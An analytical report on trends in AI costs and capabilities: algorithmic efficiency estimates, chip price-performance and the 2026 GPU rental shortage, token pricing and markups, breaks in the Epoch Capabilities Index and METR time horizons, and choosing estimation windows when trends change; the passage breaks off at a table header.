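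Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation that later developers need to match an existing model. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models for a given amount of computation. Researchers can observe catch-up progress directly by comparing models with similar scores. To measure frontier progress, they have to estimate how old methods would have performed at a scale nobody tried, usually by extrapolating from smaller runs.

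An informal online analysis estimated catch-up for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's index, the analyst fitted an exponential trend to the lowest training computation that any model had used to reach that score so far. The weighted average decline across the scores was about 60x per year, and the median was 16x. In one comparison, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba beat its predecessor after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training computation, which is equivalent to a decline of 40x per year.

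Critics objected that the rates for individual scores ranged from 2.1x to 30,000x per year, which suggests that the method is unreliable. The 30,000x series began with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an unusually large amount of computation. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold with much less. As in the price series tested earlier, the order of two releases created a huge apparent decline. Leaving out Grok 3 and another very large model lowered the weighted average to 44x but left the median at 16x, so such models explain only part of the result.

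The critics also raised the problem of training towards the tests. Reasoning models move some of the cost from training to use, so a fall in training computation overstates the total saving. The analyst's overall estimate was a 20x decline per year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. For one score, the analyst forecast a decline of about 20x over the next year, and the main critic forecast about 13x.

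The high catch-up rates don't show that algorithmic progress has accelerated since Ho and colleagues' study, because the online analysis covers more stages of training and includes savings from distillation. It also follows most scores only for their first year or two, when running costs fall fastest. To tell whether progress has accelerated, researchers would have to apply one method to the periods both studies cover.

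### Pooling the estimates

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, combined four estimates in October 2026 to study whether AI research could accelerate itself with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers. Tadepalli averaged the estimates' log slopes, which are shown here as yearly factors.

| Estimate | Factor per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress in running costs, from *The Price of Progress* | 3.2x | 1/2 |
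| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 2.7x | 1/6 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, image recognition | 2.5x | 1/6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, scale-independent gains only | 1.09x | 1/6 |
| Pooled estimate | 2.5x | |

Running costs get half the weight because the model is about how many automated researchers a given stock of chips can support. The three training estimates alone average 1.9x per year. The pool also omits newer estimates that cover all stages of training. Cunningham and colleagues list two of these, at 3.5x and 10x per year. The 3.5x estimate has a 95% interval of about 2x to 37x.

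The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's results. AI research accelerates itself in 49% of all simulations. The share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

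Even Tadepalli's range of 1.5x to 7.5x per year for the pooled rate may understate the uncertainty. It is based on the average uncertainty within each source and leaves out the disagreement between sources. As a result, the pooled distribution puts almost no probability on a rate as low as 1.09x, although that is one of its four inputs.

The average also combines estimates that apply under different conditions. Ho and colleagues measured progress while training runs were growing rapidly, whereas the 1.09x estimate is meant to exclude gains that depend on such growth. Tadepalli's question assumes a fixed supply of chips, so the 1.09x estimate may deserve more than one sixth of the weight in answering it, though it may deserve less in a forecast where training runs keep growing.

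## Chip prices, shortages and profit margins

Chip prices and profit margins, which the training studies leave out, affect what a customer pays to run a model:

price = computation needed × cost per unit of computation × markup,

where the markup is the price divided by the seller's cost. Better methods lower the first factor, and developers seldom lose that gain. The other two factors can rise as well as fall, so the price can change direction even when the methods do not change.

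### Chip performance per dollar

Epoch AI measures performance per dollar by adding up the peak computing performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter and dividing by what buyers spent on them. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a slower trend since the early 2010s, with a doubling time of about two and a half years, or 1.3x per year.

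Almost all of the recent growth in performance per dollar came in one year, when buyers switched from Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) to its Blackwell chips (such as the B200 and GB300). The table, calculated from Epoch AI's data, gives the average performance per dollar of each quarter's purchases as a multiple of that of an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Quarter | Performance per dollar | Rise per quarter since previous row |
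|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | |
| Q3 2024 | 1.03 | 2% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 25% |
| Q1 2025 | 1.60 | 24% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 22% |
| Q3 2025 | 2.27 | 16% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 2% |

Epoch AI describes this growth as coming in spurts and reports no formal test for a break. A search for a break in the 11 quarterly changes gives a maximum F of 13.5, in late 2024. That is well above Andrews's threshold of 8.7, but the threshold assumes a large sample of unrelated changes. These changes are related, because a new generation of chips takes about a year to displace the old one and produces several large rises in a row. By the end of 2025, Blackwell chips made up nearly 80% of spending and the growth had almost stopped. The data therefore fit a level shift spread over a year better than a lasting change in the rate. They cover only one such changeover, too few to tell whether the long-run trend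 has changed.

Epoch AI's series ends in 2025 and uses one fixed price for each chip except the H100. It therefore doesn't capture the shortage that followed, which made the same chips more expensive.

### Rents and memory prices in 2025 and 2026

Many AI companies rent chips by the hour. The hourly rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*, a report by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. In 2025, most observers had expected H100 rents to drop as Blackwell chips became available. If the rent had followed the long-run hardware trend, it would have fallen to about $1.51 by March, so the actual rent was 55% above trend.

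Rents for newer chips rose more. The investor Tunguz reports that the B200's rent rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. By October, rents had risen 160% since January for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. List prices followed, with Amazon's cloud service raising its rate for prepaid H100 capacity by 15% between August and October, according to IntuitionLabs.

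Demand grew quickly because AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, use far more tokens than chatbots. Memory was also scarce, and SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types were four to five times as high in early 2026 as a year before. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data-centre operators postponed new installations, which further reduced the supply of chips for rent.

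Manufacturers cannot relieve such a shortage quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processor, as the limits on AI chip output in 2025. The four largest AI chip designers used about 90% of the world's supply of both, but only 12% of the world's advanced processor output. A new chip factory takes several years to build and may cost tens of billions of dollars. Fortune (2026) notes that manufacturers are reluctant to expand in case demand collapses before they recover the money.

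Rents then weakened in November 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply. An executive cited in NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Chinese-language summary of that report, said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had recently fallen 30–40%. Broader measures fell less. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that the on-demand rent of a B200 dropped 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, and that SemiAnalysis put the month's fall in B300 and GB300 contracts at 10%. SpaceX, which both uses and rents out chips, cut its hourly rate for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 to between $10 and $12, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. But Elon Musk, its chief executive, said rents for large, well-connected blocks of chips were still rising.

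Any apparent break in rental prices may come partly from the choice of source. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. An analyst who switched from the transaction index to advertised prices would record a 29% jump even if neither had changed. Prices for spare capacity vary even more. According to the German report *Nebius Aktie unter Druck* (2026), the cloud company Nebius offered the B300 one evening in early December for $1.00 an hour in Britain and $17.10 in another European region.

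Changes in rents also affect AI companies at different times. A developer with a five-year contract keeps paying the agreed rate through a shortage, while a small company that rents by the month pays the new rate almost at once. A rise in rents therefore reaches token prices gradually, and sellers may accept a smaller margin rather than pass on the full increase.

### Why arithmetic speed misstates running costs

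Performance per dollar usually refers to peak arithmetic speed. A chip generating text rarely reaches that speed, because it spends most of its time waiting for data. For each new token, it reads all the model's active parameters from memory, along with the stored record of the conversation so far. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the investment firm Wing, estimates that a chip shared by few users does one or two operations per byte read, although it is built to do 200 to 300. Serving many users at once helps, because each read of the parameters then produces a token for every user, but each user's record also takes up memory. Faster and larger memory can therefore lower the cost of a token even if arithmetic speed stays the same.

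Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index is meant to account for this. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at the same time in a typical agent task. According to the Russian report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the model in this task has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones per request. The result depends on the chip's arithmetic speed, the size and speed of its memory, the connections between chips, and the chip's ability to calculate with low-precision numbers.

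In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the capacity to run agents on all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6x (90% interval 4.2x to 5.1x) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while the chips' 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6x. Neither figure measures how fast costs fell, since both grow when companies buy more chips. Their ratio is more useful because it implies that the average chip could serve about 1.8 times as many agent requests per unit of peak arithmetic as a year earlier. Even if the cost of arithmetic had not changed, hardware would have cut the cost of such a request about 1.8-fold.

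Most of the gain came from Blackwell chips. In Epoch AI's model, one GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of an H200, and Blackwell chips provide about 73% of the total agent capacity but only half of the peak arithmetic. The index is an estimate of potential and doesn't account for how mature the software is. When Epoch AI checked it against the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half of the predicted output. If every chip fell short by the same proportion, the growth rate would be unchanged, but if new chips fell short by more than old ones, 4.6x would be too high.

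Direct measurements also show larger gains than chip specifications suggest. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compared two Blackwell systems running a large DeepSeek model. Based on the relevant specifications, the newer system is at most 1.5 times as fast. It costs 1.2 times as much per hour, so its expected performance per dollar is at most 1.25 times that of the older system. The best measured result was 2.31 times, because the newer system's extra memory allowed a more efficient way of dividing the model among the chips.

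If hardware contributes more than its arithmetic speed implies, studies that subtract a standard hardware trend from the fall in prices overstate how much algorithms contributed. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted a hardware trend of 1.4x per year. Any error in their estimate is probably smaller than the index implies, because exam questions need much less memory than long agent tasks.

### How a shrinking margin speeds up one year's decline

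Suppose that better algorithms cut the computation needed for the company's $10 request 3x per year and hardware gets 1.3x cheaper per year, so the seller's cost falls 3 × 1.3 = 3.9x per year. The seller initially charges four times its cost. During the first year, a competitor forces it to charge only twice its cost, and that ratio then stays the same.

| Year | Seller's cost | Markup | Price | Fall in price over the year | Price if the first year's rate continued |
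|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.50 | 4 | $10.00 | | $10.00 |
| 1 | 64 cents | 2 | $1.28 | 7.8x | $1.28 |
| 2 | 16 cents | 2 | 33 cents | 3.9x | 16 cents |
| 3 | 4.2 cents | 2 | 8.4 cents | 3.9x | 2.1 cents |

The lower markup keeps the price at half what it would otherwise be, but it speeds up the decline only in the first year. To keep prices falling 7.8x per year, the seller would have to sell at cost in the second year and at half its cost in the third. If the seller instead restored its old markup in the third year, the price would fall only 1.95x that year.

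A chip shortage has a similar effect in the opposite direction. If the cost of computing doubled in the first year instead of falling 1.3x, the seller's cost would fall only 1.5x. If the cost of computing then returned to its old trend line, the seller's cost would fall 10x in the second year. Progress would appear to slow sharply and then surge, although algorithms improved 3x in both years and the total fall was 15x, the same as without the shortage.

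### Price cuts and price rises in 2026

A seller may lower its markup because rivals undercut it, because investors will cover its losses, or because it accepts less profit to gain customers. All three look the same in a price series, and the price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna shows how hard they are to distinguish from a fall in cost.

OpenAI made the 80% cut described earlier on 30 July 2026, three weeks after launching the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cut to greater efficiency, but the gains it quantifies are much smaller. One set of improvements lowered the cost of serving a model by 20%, and another made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If both apply to Luna and do not overlap, they lower its cost about 1.4-fold, while the price fell fivefold. The remaining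 factor of 3.5 must come from gains that OpenAI did not quantify or from a lower markup. A lower markup is plausible because Axios mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

The cut greatly affects measured rates. OpenAI says Luna performs about as well as the best models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task, a 17-fold fall in a year. At Luna's launch price, the cost would have been 30%, a 3.3-fold fall. On a log scale, more than half of the year's decline therefore happened on the day of the cut, and a forecaster who extends the 17-fold rate is assuming another cut of that size every year.

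A temporary discount lowers a model's price when it starts and raises it when it ends, although the cost of running the model stays the same. The price-tracking site tokenpricing.pages.dev listed a 75% discount on DeepSeek's V4 Pro that was due to end on 31 May 2026, when the price would quadruple. Prices will also fall more slowly than costs if sellers keep part of their savings. Fortune cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that AI providers are unlikely to pass on savings in full.

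### Why token spending is not a price

The Silicon Data LLM Token Expenditure Index tracks what users pay for tokens. It combines prices with usage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile*, and Silicon Data itself has warned against reading it as a price. The index nearly doubled between December 2025 and May 2026, then fell almost 20% by early July. Investors took the fall as a sign that AI companies were losing the power to set prices, though changes in usage can also move the index.

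Suppose customers buy half their tokens from a model that costs $10 per million and half from one that costs $1. They pay $5.50 per million on average. If the expensive model's share drops to 38%, the average falls by 20%, to $4.42, although neither model's price has changed. If customers instead move to the expensive model, the average can rise even while both models get cheaper. The index's near-doubling is therefore not evidence that the same token cost twice as much in May as in December.

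Prices, usage and spending can diverge widely within a month. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price, weighted by token volume, fell 39% from October to November 2026, while spending rose 8%. At that rate, the average price would fall nearly 400-fold in a year. The drop may partly reflect lower prices and partly a shift towards cheaper models, but the average alone cannot separate the two.

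### Which breaks are likely to be temporary

The rise in chip rents will probably reverse, because high rents encourage manufacturers to expand. High silicon prices likewise encouraged expansion before solar module prices resumed their decline. The timing is much less certain. In July, the Los Angeles Times reported that high-bandwidth memory and the best chips had sold out for 2026 and that buyers could expect no real relief until 2028. Rents were lower in November, but a few weeks of data are not enough to tell whether the rise has begun to reverse or has only paused.

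The surge in agent capacity is also likely to fade, though the gains already made will remain. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, while total capacity grew 4.6-fold, so the total's growth should slow towards 3.3-fold. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next chips, Vera Rubin, to have about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300, which has eight times the capacity of the H200. Customers can likewise keep Luna's lower price, but the rate of decline should return to what algorithms and hardware can sustain.

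A slowdown in one source of hardware progress could be permanent. Like Appenzeller, Epoch AI sees little room to further shorten the numbers that chips calculate with. Each halving of their length roughly doubles the speed, so going from 32 bits to 4 gives about an eightfold gain, or 1.2x per year if spread over a decade. Epoch AI's 49% trend would not show the end of these gains, because it weights each operation by the number of bits, which excludes them. But if the 3.9x decline in the example included this source, customers would see the decline slow to about 3.2x per year, and no increase in chip supply would restore the old rate.

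## Breaks in capability trends and the rising cost of the newest models

A cost-decline rate applies only once some model has reached a given performance level. A company planning a service that needs a better model than any now on sale must also forecast when such a model will arrive and what it will initially cost.

Suppose the service makes money once the cost of a request falls to one cent, and needs a model 14 points above today's best on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. In the table, progress on the index is either 14 or 6 points a year, and the cost of a request falls 13x per year once such a model arrives.

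| Rise in the best score | Model arrives after | One cent after, if a request costs $10 on arrival | One cent after, if it costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 1.0 years | 3.7 years | 4.6 years |
| 6 points a year | 2.3 years | 5.0 years | 5.9 years |

The slower capability trend delays the service by 16 months, and the higher price on arrival delays it by another 11.

### The break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

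The index uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described earlier. Epoch AI scales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum.

In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, using only models that beat all earlier ones of the same kind. The line for the 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises 14 points a year. The line for the ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises 6 points a year. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other, so the proposed break is both a level shift and a slope change.

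Epoch AI split the data by type of model rather than searching for the best date, but it already knew that this split fitted well. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which it published in April, had compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The report fitted each curve to the data up to some date, scored its predictions for the next six months, and repeated this with later dates. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall on three of four measures of capability. Only two of the 13 reasoning models in the September fit came out after that report, so the fit is hardly an independent test.

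Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the evidence for an acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a sudden break. The three measures also lean towards mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models most easily. On the fourth measure, based on the WeirdML coding tasks, a single line predicted best, though that record covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

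An earlier analysis by Epoch AI did search for the date of the bend. It fitted two connected lines to the best score over time, trying 5,000 possible dates for the point where they meet, and chose 8 April 2024. The rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The model with the bend did better on both the Akaike and Schwarz criteria, and the published values imply an F-statistic of about 10. That is only slightly above 8.7, Andrews's threshold for cases where the date is searched for, and that threshold is too low for a record of 17 models.

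The 90% interval for the break date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before the first reasoning models were released. This may be because the trend lines are required to meet at the break. If scores jumped in September 2024, joined lines could only approximate the jump by bending earlier.

The size of the slope change depends heavily on GPT-4. GPT-4 held the non-reasoning record for almost a year, and the model that took the record in February 2024 beat it by only 0.3 points. Over the following year, non-reasoning models gained 11 points. Refitting the non-reasoning line without GPT-4 raises its slope from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year, not far below the reasoning models' 14. A forecaster who expects progress to return to its old rate if reasoning stops improving therefore has to decide whether that rate is 6, 8 or 11 points a year.

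### The scores of November 2026

Epoch AI's newsletter gave Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, a score of 174. The September trend line, extended to that date, predicts 168, with a 90% interval from about 164 to 174. The new score is therefore at the upper edge of that interval, about five months ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon matched it, according to Zvi's newsletter *AI #195*, so more than one developer has reached this score.

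It is still too early to call this a new break. In mid-August, an analyst could have reported a slowdown, because no model had yet beaten Fable 5's June score of 162.5 and the best score was two points below the trend line. But from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, scores rose at a rate of 27 points a year, twice the trend.

Existing models' scores also change when a new test or model is added. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol led the index, with Fable 5 at 161 and Claude Opus 5 at 159, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. In the September data, both Claude models had gained at least a point and Sol had dropped behind them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page gives that model 155, up from 153.3 in September, and lists 173 as the highest score of any model. A revision of one or two points would account for part of the six-point surprise. A fair test would refit the whole trend line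 to scores estimated at the same time.

### METR's task lengths

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can do. Its main metric, the 50% time horizon, is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's 2025 study found that this horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, which is 3.3x growth per year.

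Capability growth seems to have sped up in 2024, but analysts disagree on when and by how much. Epoch AI found growth 40% faster from October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, an online post, dates the change to February or March 2024, months before the first reasoning model came out, and notes that several non-reasoning models lie on the faster trend. The non-reasoning scores on the index also suggest this. The title of another post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, implies a doubling every 3.6 months.

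Such differences can easily arise with so few models. In the data that Epoch AI used, the horizon rose from 22 minutes for o1-preview in September 2024 to 91 minutes for o3 in April 2025, a rate of 11x per year. If the endpoint is instead Grok 4, which reached 110 minutes in July 2025, the rate is 7x per year. The interval for o3's horizon alone runs from 46 to 163 minutes.

The agreement between METR's measure and the index is weaker evidence of a real acceleration in capability than it appears. *General capability and capabilities generally* argues that the tests depend heavily on the models they measure, so both measures may have accelerated in 2024 because of a shared flaw in measurement. It also compares the index to IQ, where equal steps on the scale need not be equal steps in ability. A rise of 14 points a year is therefore constant on the scale defined by the statistical model, but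 not necessarily in ability.

METR's measure also has few tasks left that frontier models fail, and in May 2026 Anterola, Ball and colleagues judged it close to its limit for this reason. Horizons estimated from so few failures are imprecise, so a later change in pace would be hard to detect.

### The case for a plateau

A steady trend can also consist of several technologies that each level off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to METR's horizons for 15 leading models. Such a curve grows exponentially at first, climbs fastest at half its final height (the inflection point), and then flattens.

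They fitted one curve to the whole record and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. They then separated a model's basic ability from its reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

where base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models without it. Here the base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was due to do so in June 2026.

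Because the curves are multiplied, their log growth rates add up. The product grows very fast while several technologies are in their early phase. Each technology stops contributing to growth when it flattens, and once all of them have flattened, growth stops unless someone invents another. Until then, new technologies can replace old ones smoothly enough for the total to look like a single exponential. On this view, extending METR's trend assumes that breakthroughs will keep arriving in time to sustain it.

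The S-curves fitted the horizons better than METR's exponential did, but this is weak evidence. Ge and colleagues measured the errors in minutes, so the few models with the longest horizons dominate the comparison, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. The fitting method alone can greatly change the result. A version with exponential curves for both base and reasoning can reproduce METR's curve exactly, yet it had a mean squared error of 2,875, against 340 for METR's simpler exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and present the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

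Later results count against the single curve. Its inflection point falls between o3 and Grok 4, at a horizon of roughly 100 minutes, so it should level off at around 200 minutes. METR's tasks include research problems that take an expert about eight hours. A model with a 200-minute horizon would fail most of these, but by May 2026 the best models were failing few tasks of any kind.

The two-curve version has been tested less, because its forecast differs from METR's only after early July 2026. A plateau in capability should also appear on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the best score there rose by more than 11 points between June and November. This contradicts the prediction, though it covers only five months.

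A weaker form of the argument remains plausible. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* wrote that the 80% horizon, the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly as developers expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and return to its earlier slope after o3. The commenter suggested that this training at first used so little computation that developers could multiply it many times over, but that it now takes up a large share of their computation. If so, the acceleration was a level shift spread over about a year, like the switch to Blackwell chips.

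In November 2026, METR looked for such limits in an assessment of research at Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months, and it saw a significant risk of even faster progress. The assessment is a subjective judgement about one company, which redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### A fixed baseline for detecting breaks

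All these comparisons depend on which period counts as normal. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating progress at least five times faster than trend, for at least three months, as a sign that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The paper requires measuring the trend over a fixed period, such as 2024.

Measuring progress against a moving baseline would miss a steady acceleration. Suppose each year's gain in the best score is 40% larger than the last. A comparison with the previous year would always show progress 1.4 times as fast and would never trigger an alarm, even though by the sixth year progress would be 5.4 times as fast as in the first.

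The same can happen with costs. If costs are falling 13x per year and the log slope of the decline shrinks by a fifth each year, the annual decline goes to 7.8x, then 5.2x, then 3.7x. An analyst who compares each year only with the previous one sees a modest change every time, although the slope has nearly halved in three years.

The rule divides the gain in score between two of a company's leading models by the time between them, then divides that rate by the baseline rate. Anterola and colleagues applied it to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's own version of the index. The score rose from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 161 for Mythos in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. Their baseline was 16.4 points a year, measured from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so progress was 2.7 times as fast as the baseline, well below the threshold. On Epoch AI's scores, with the same two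 models as the baseline, progress from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 was about 1.8 times as fast.

The fixed baseline is still not neutral, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a reasoning model. The baseline therefore already includes the jump from reasoning, which makes later progress look less unusual. A rate measured between two models is also noisy. The ratio is 3.3 when the starting point is Opus 4.6, which was released only two months before Mythos. The three-month minimum partly guards against this.

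### What the newest models cost

*The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the record-holding model rose by 3x to 18x per year in its tests. Releases in 2026 show that this increase is uneven.

In June, running Artificial Analysis's test suite on Claude Fable 5 cost $9,940, twice as much as on Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher. Its tokens also cost exactly twice as much, so the whole increase in cost came from the higher token price, not from longer answers. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 12 days earlier, so any yearly rate calculated from this pair is meaningless.

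The last few points of performance are the most expensive. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that Fable 5 cost $3.48 per task on a set of business strategy and operations tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 12 points lower and cost $0.03 per task.

Such premiums can shrink within weeks. In late July, Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's main index at $2.03 per task, while Fable 5 scored 60 at $2.75. Opus 5 was slightly behind Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so whether this counts as a price cut at a fixed capability level depends on which index is used.

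A record-setting model can also have lower token prices. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. These prices are 20% lower than Fable 5's at launch, although a task could still cost more if Fable 5.2 uses more tokens.

Revisions to the tests can also create breaks in these costs. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, describes three versions of Artificial Analysis's index within about a week. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66, then 57, then 53, while GPT-6 Astra scored 61, then 55, then 53. In the last version, an average task cost $7.63 with Fable 5.1, about twice the $3.69 in the launch report cited earlier. An analyst who joined those two figures would record a doubling in cost that probably came mostly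 from the new tests. Astra tied with Fable 5.1 in that version but cost only $3.26 per task, so the "cost of the frontier" at that date depends on which model the analyst counts.

### How both trends can hold at once

As the hypothetical case at the start showed, a new record can cost more even while every fixed score gets cheaper. In logarithms,

growth in the cost of the best model = p × v − k,

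where p is the log cost of one extra point at a given date, v is the number of points gained per year and k is the log rate at which a fixed score gets cheaper. The gap between Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro works out at about 1.5x per point. Suppose that this held along a whole scale and that every fixed score got 13x cheaper per year.

| Rise in the best score | Cost of the extra points | Fall at a fixed score | Cost of the best model after a year |
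|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 11x | 13x | 0.9 times as high |
| 10 points a year | 58x | 13x | 4.4 times as high |
| 14 points a year | 292x | 13x | 22 times as high |

Faster progress can turn a slight fall in the cost of the best model into a steep rise, even if known capability levels keep getting cheaper at the same rate. This result is very sensitive to how much each extra point raises the cost. The step from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 implies only about 1.2x per point, and at that figure even progress of 14 points a year would leave the cost of the best model roughly flat. A forecast of frontier costs therefore needs the rate of progress, the cost increase per point, and k, the rate at which known levels get cheaper. Each of these may break separately. For a service that already works well enough with an existing model, only k matters.

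A more expensive task may also replace more work. Suppose one model does a job that takes a human one hour for $5, and its successor does a ten-hour job for $50. The cost per task has risen tenfold, but both models cost 5% as much as a human who charges $100 an hour. The cost per task at the frontier can therefore rise while the price of the work done stays constant, provided the customer needs the longer tasks.

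Training a model to match an old one also gets cheaper, but developers spend about 3.5x more each year to build better ones, so the capability trend depends partly on budgets. Epoch AI estimates that training computation grows 5x per year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of 2.7 per year. Together, these estimates imply that effective computation grows 13.5x per year. If spending stopped growing, cheaper chips might still increase training computation 1.4x per year, and effective computation would grow 3.8x per year, about half as fast on a log scale.

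If training budgets were frozen and index points rose in proportion to the logarithm of effective computation, the best score would gain about 7 points a year instead of 14. The jump in 2024 shows that this proportion can change, and some of the gain from better methods would fade if training runs stopped growing. A freeze could considerably delay new performance levels while the cost of existing ones kept falling.

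## Forecasting when the rate may change

A forecaster who suspects that the rate has changed must decide how much of the record to use. Suppose the company in the earlier examples has 12 quarterly changes in log cost and knows that the rate changed after the eighth. Averaging only the last four changes gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the current rate. Averaging all 12 reduces the noise but biases the estimate toward the old rate.

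*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) showed that it is often better to keep some data from before the break, although the usual advice is to discard them all. If the break is small enough, the old data reduce the noise by more than they add in bias.

### When old data help

Let T₁ be the number of changes before the break and T₂ the number after it. Each change has random noise with standard deviation s, and the average change shifts by Δ at the break. Using only the recent data gives an expected squared error of s²/T₂ in the estimated rate. Using everything gives

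[T₁Δ / (T₁ + T₂)]² + s² / (T₁ + T₂),

where the first term is the squared bias and the second is the remaining noise. Setting this below s²/T₂ and simplifying gives the condition under which the full record does better:

Δ² < s²(T₁ + T₂) / (T₁T₂).

With eight quarters before the break, four after it and s = 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.06, so the full record forecasts better only if Δ is below 0.245 per quarter. The gap between declines of 47% and 32% per quarter is 0.249 on the log scale, almost exactly the threshold. For that slowdown, a forecaster would do about equally well using the four quarters after the break or all 12. If s were 0.25, the threshold would drop to 0.153 and the full record would do worse.

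The threshold also equals the standard error of the estimated change in the rate. Old data therefore improve the forecast when the true change is smaller than one standard error, but a test at the 5% level typically detects a change only when the estimate is at least about two standard errors. If the true change is between one and two standard errors, using the full record makes the forecast worse, yet the test will usually not detect the change.

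The forecaster can also keep only part of the old data. In the example, the best single window starts two quarters before the break and has a typical error of 0.183 per quarter, compared with 0.200 for the last four quarters alone. Pesaran and Timmermann found that the best window includes more old data when the break is small, when few observations follow it, and when the noise increased at the break. But finding this window requires the date and size of the break, and a forecaster rarely knows either.

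### Averaging and discounting

One way around this is to make the same forecast from windows of many lengths and average the results. The company would estimate the rate from the last three quarters, then the last four, and so on up to all 12, and average the ten estimates. The latest quarters appear in every window and the oldest in only one, so recent data count most.

Discounting does something similar with a single formula. Each quarter gets a fixed fraction, say 80%, of the next quarter's weight, and the weights are scaled to sum to one. The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) in the estimated log rate per quarter, again with s = 0.4.

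| Method | No break | Slowdown from 47% to 32% | Slowdown from 66% to 32% |
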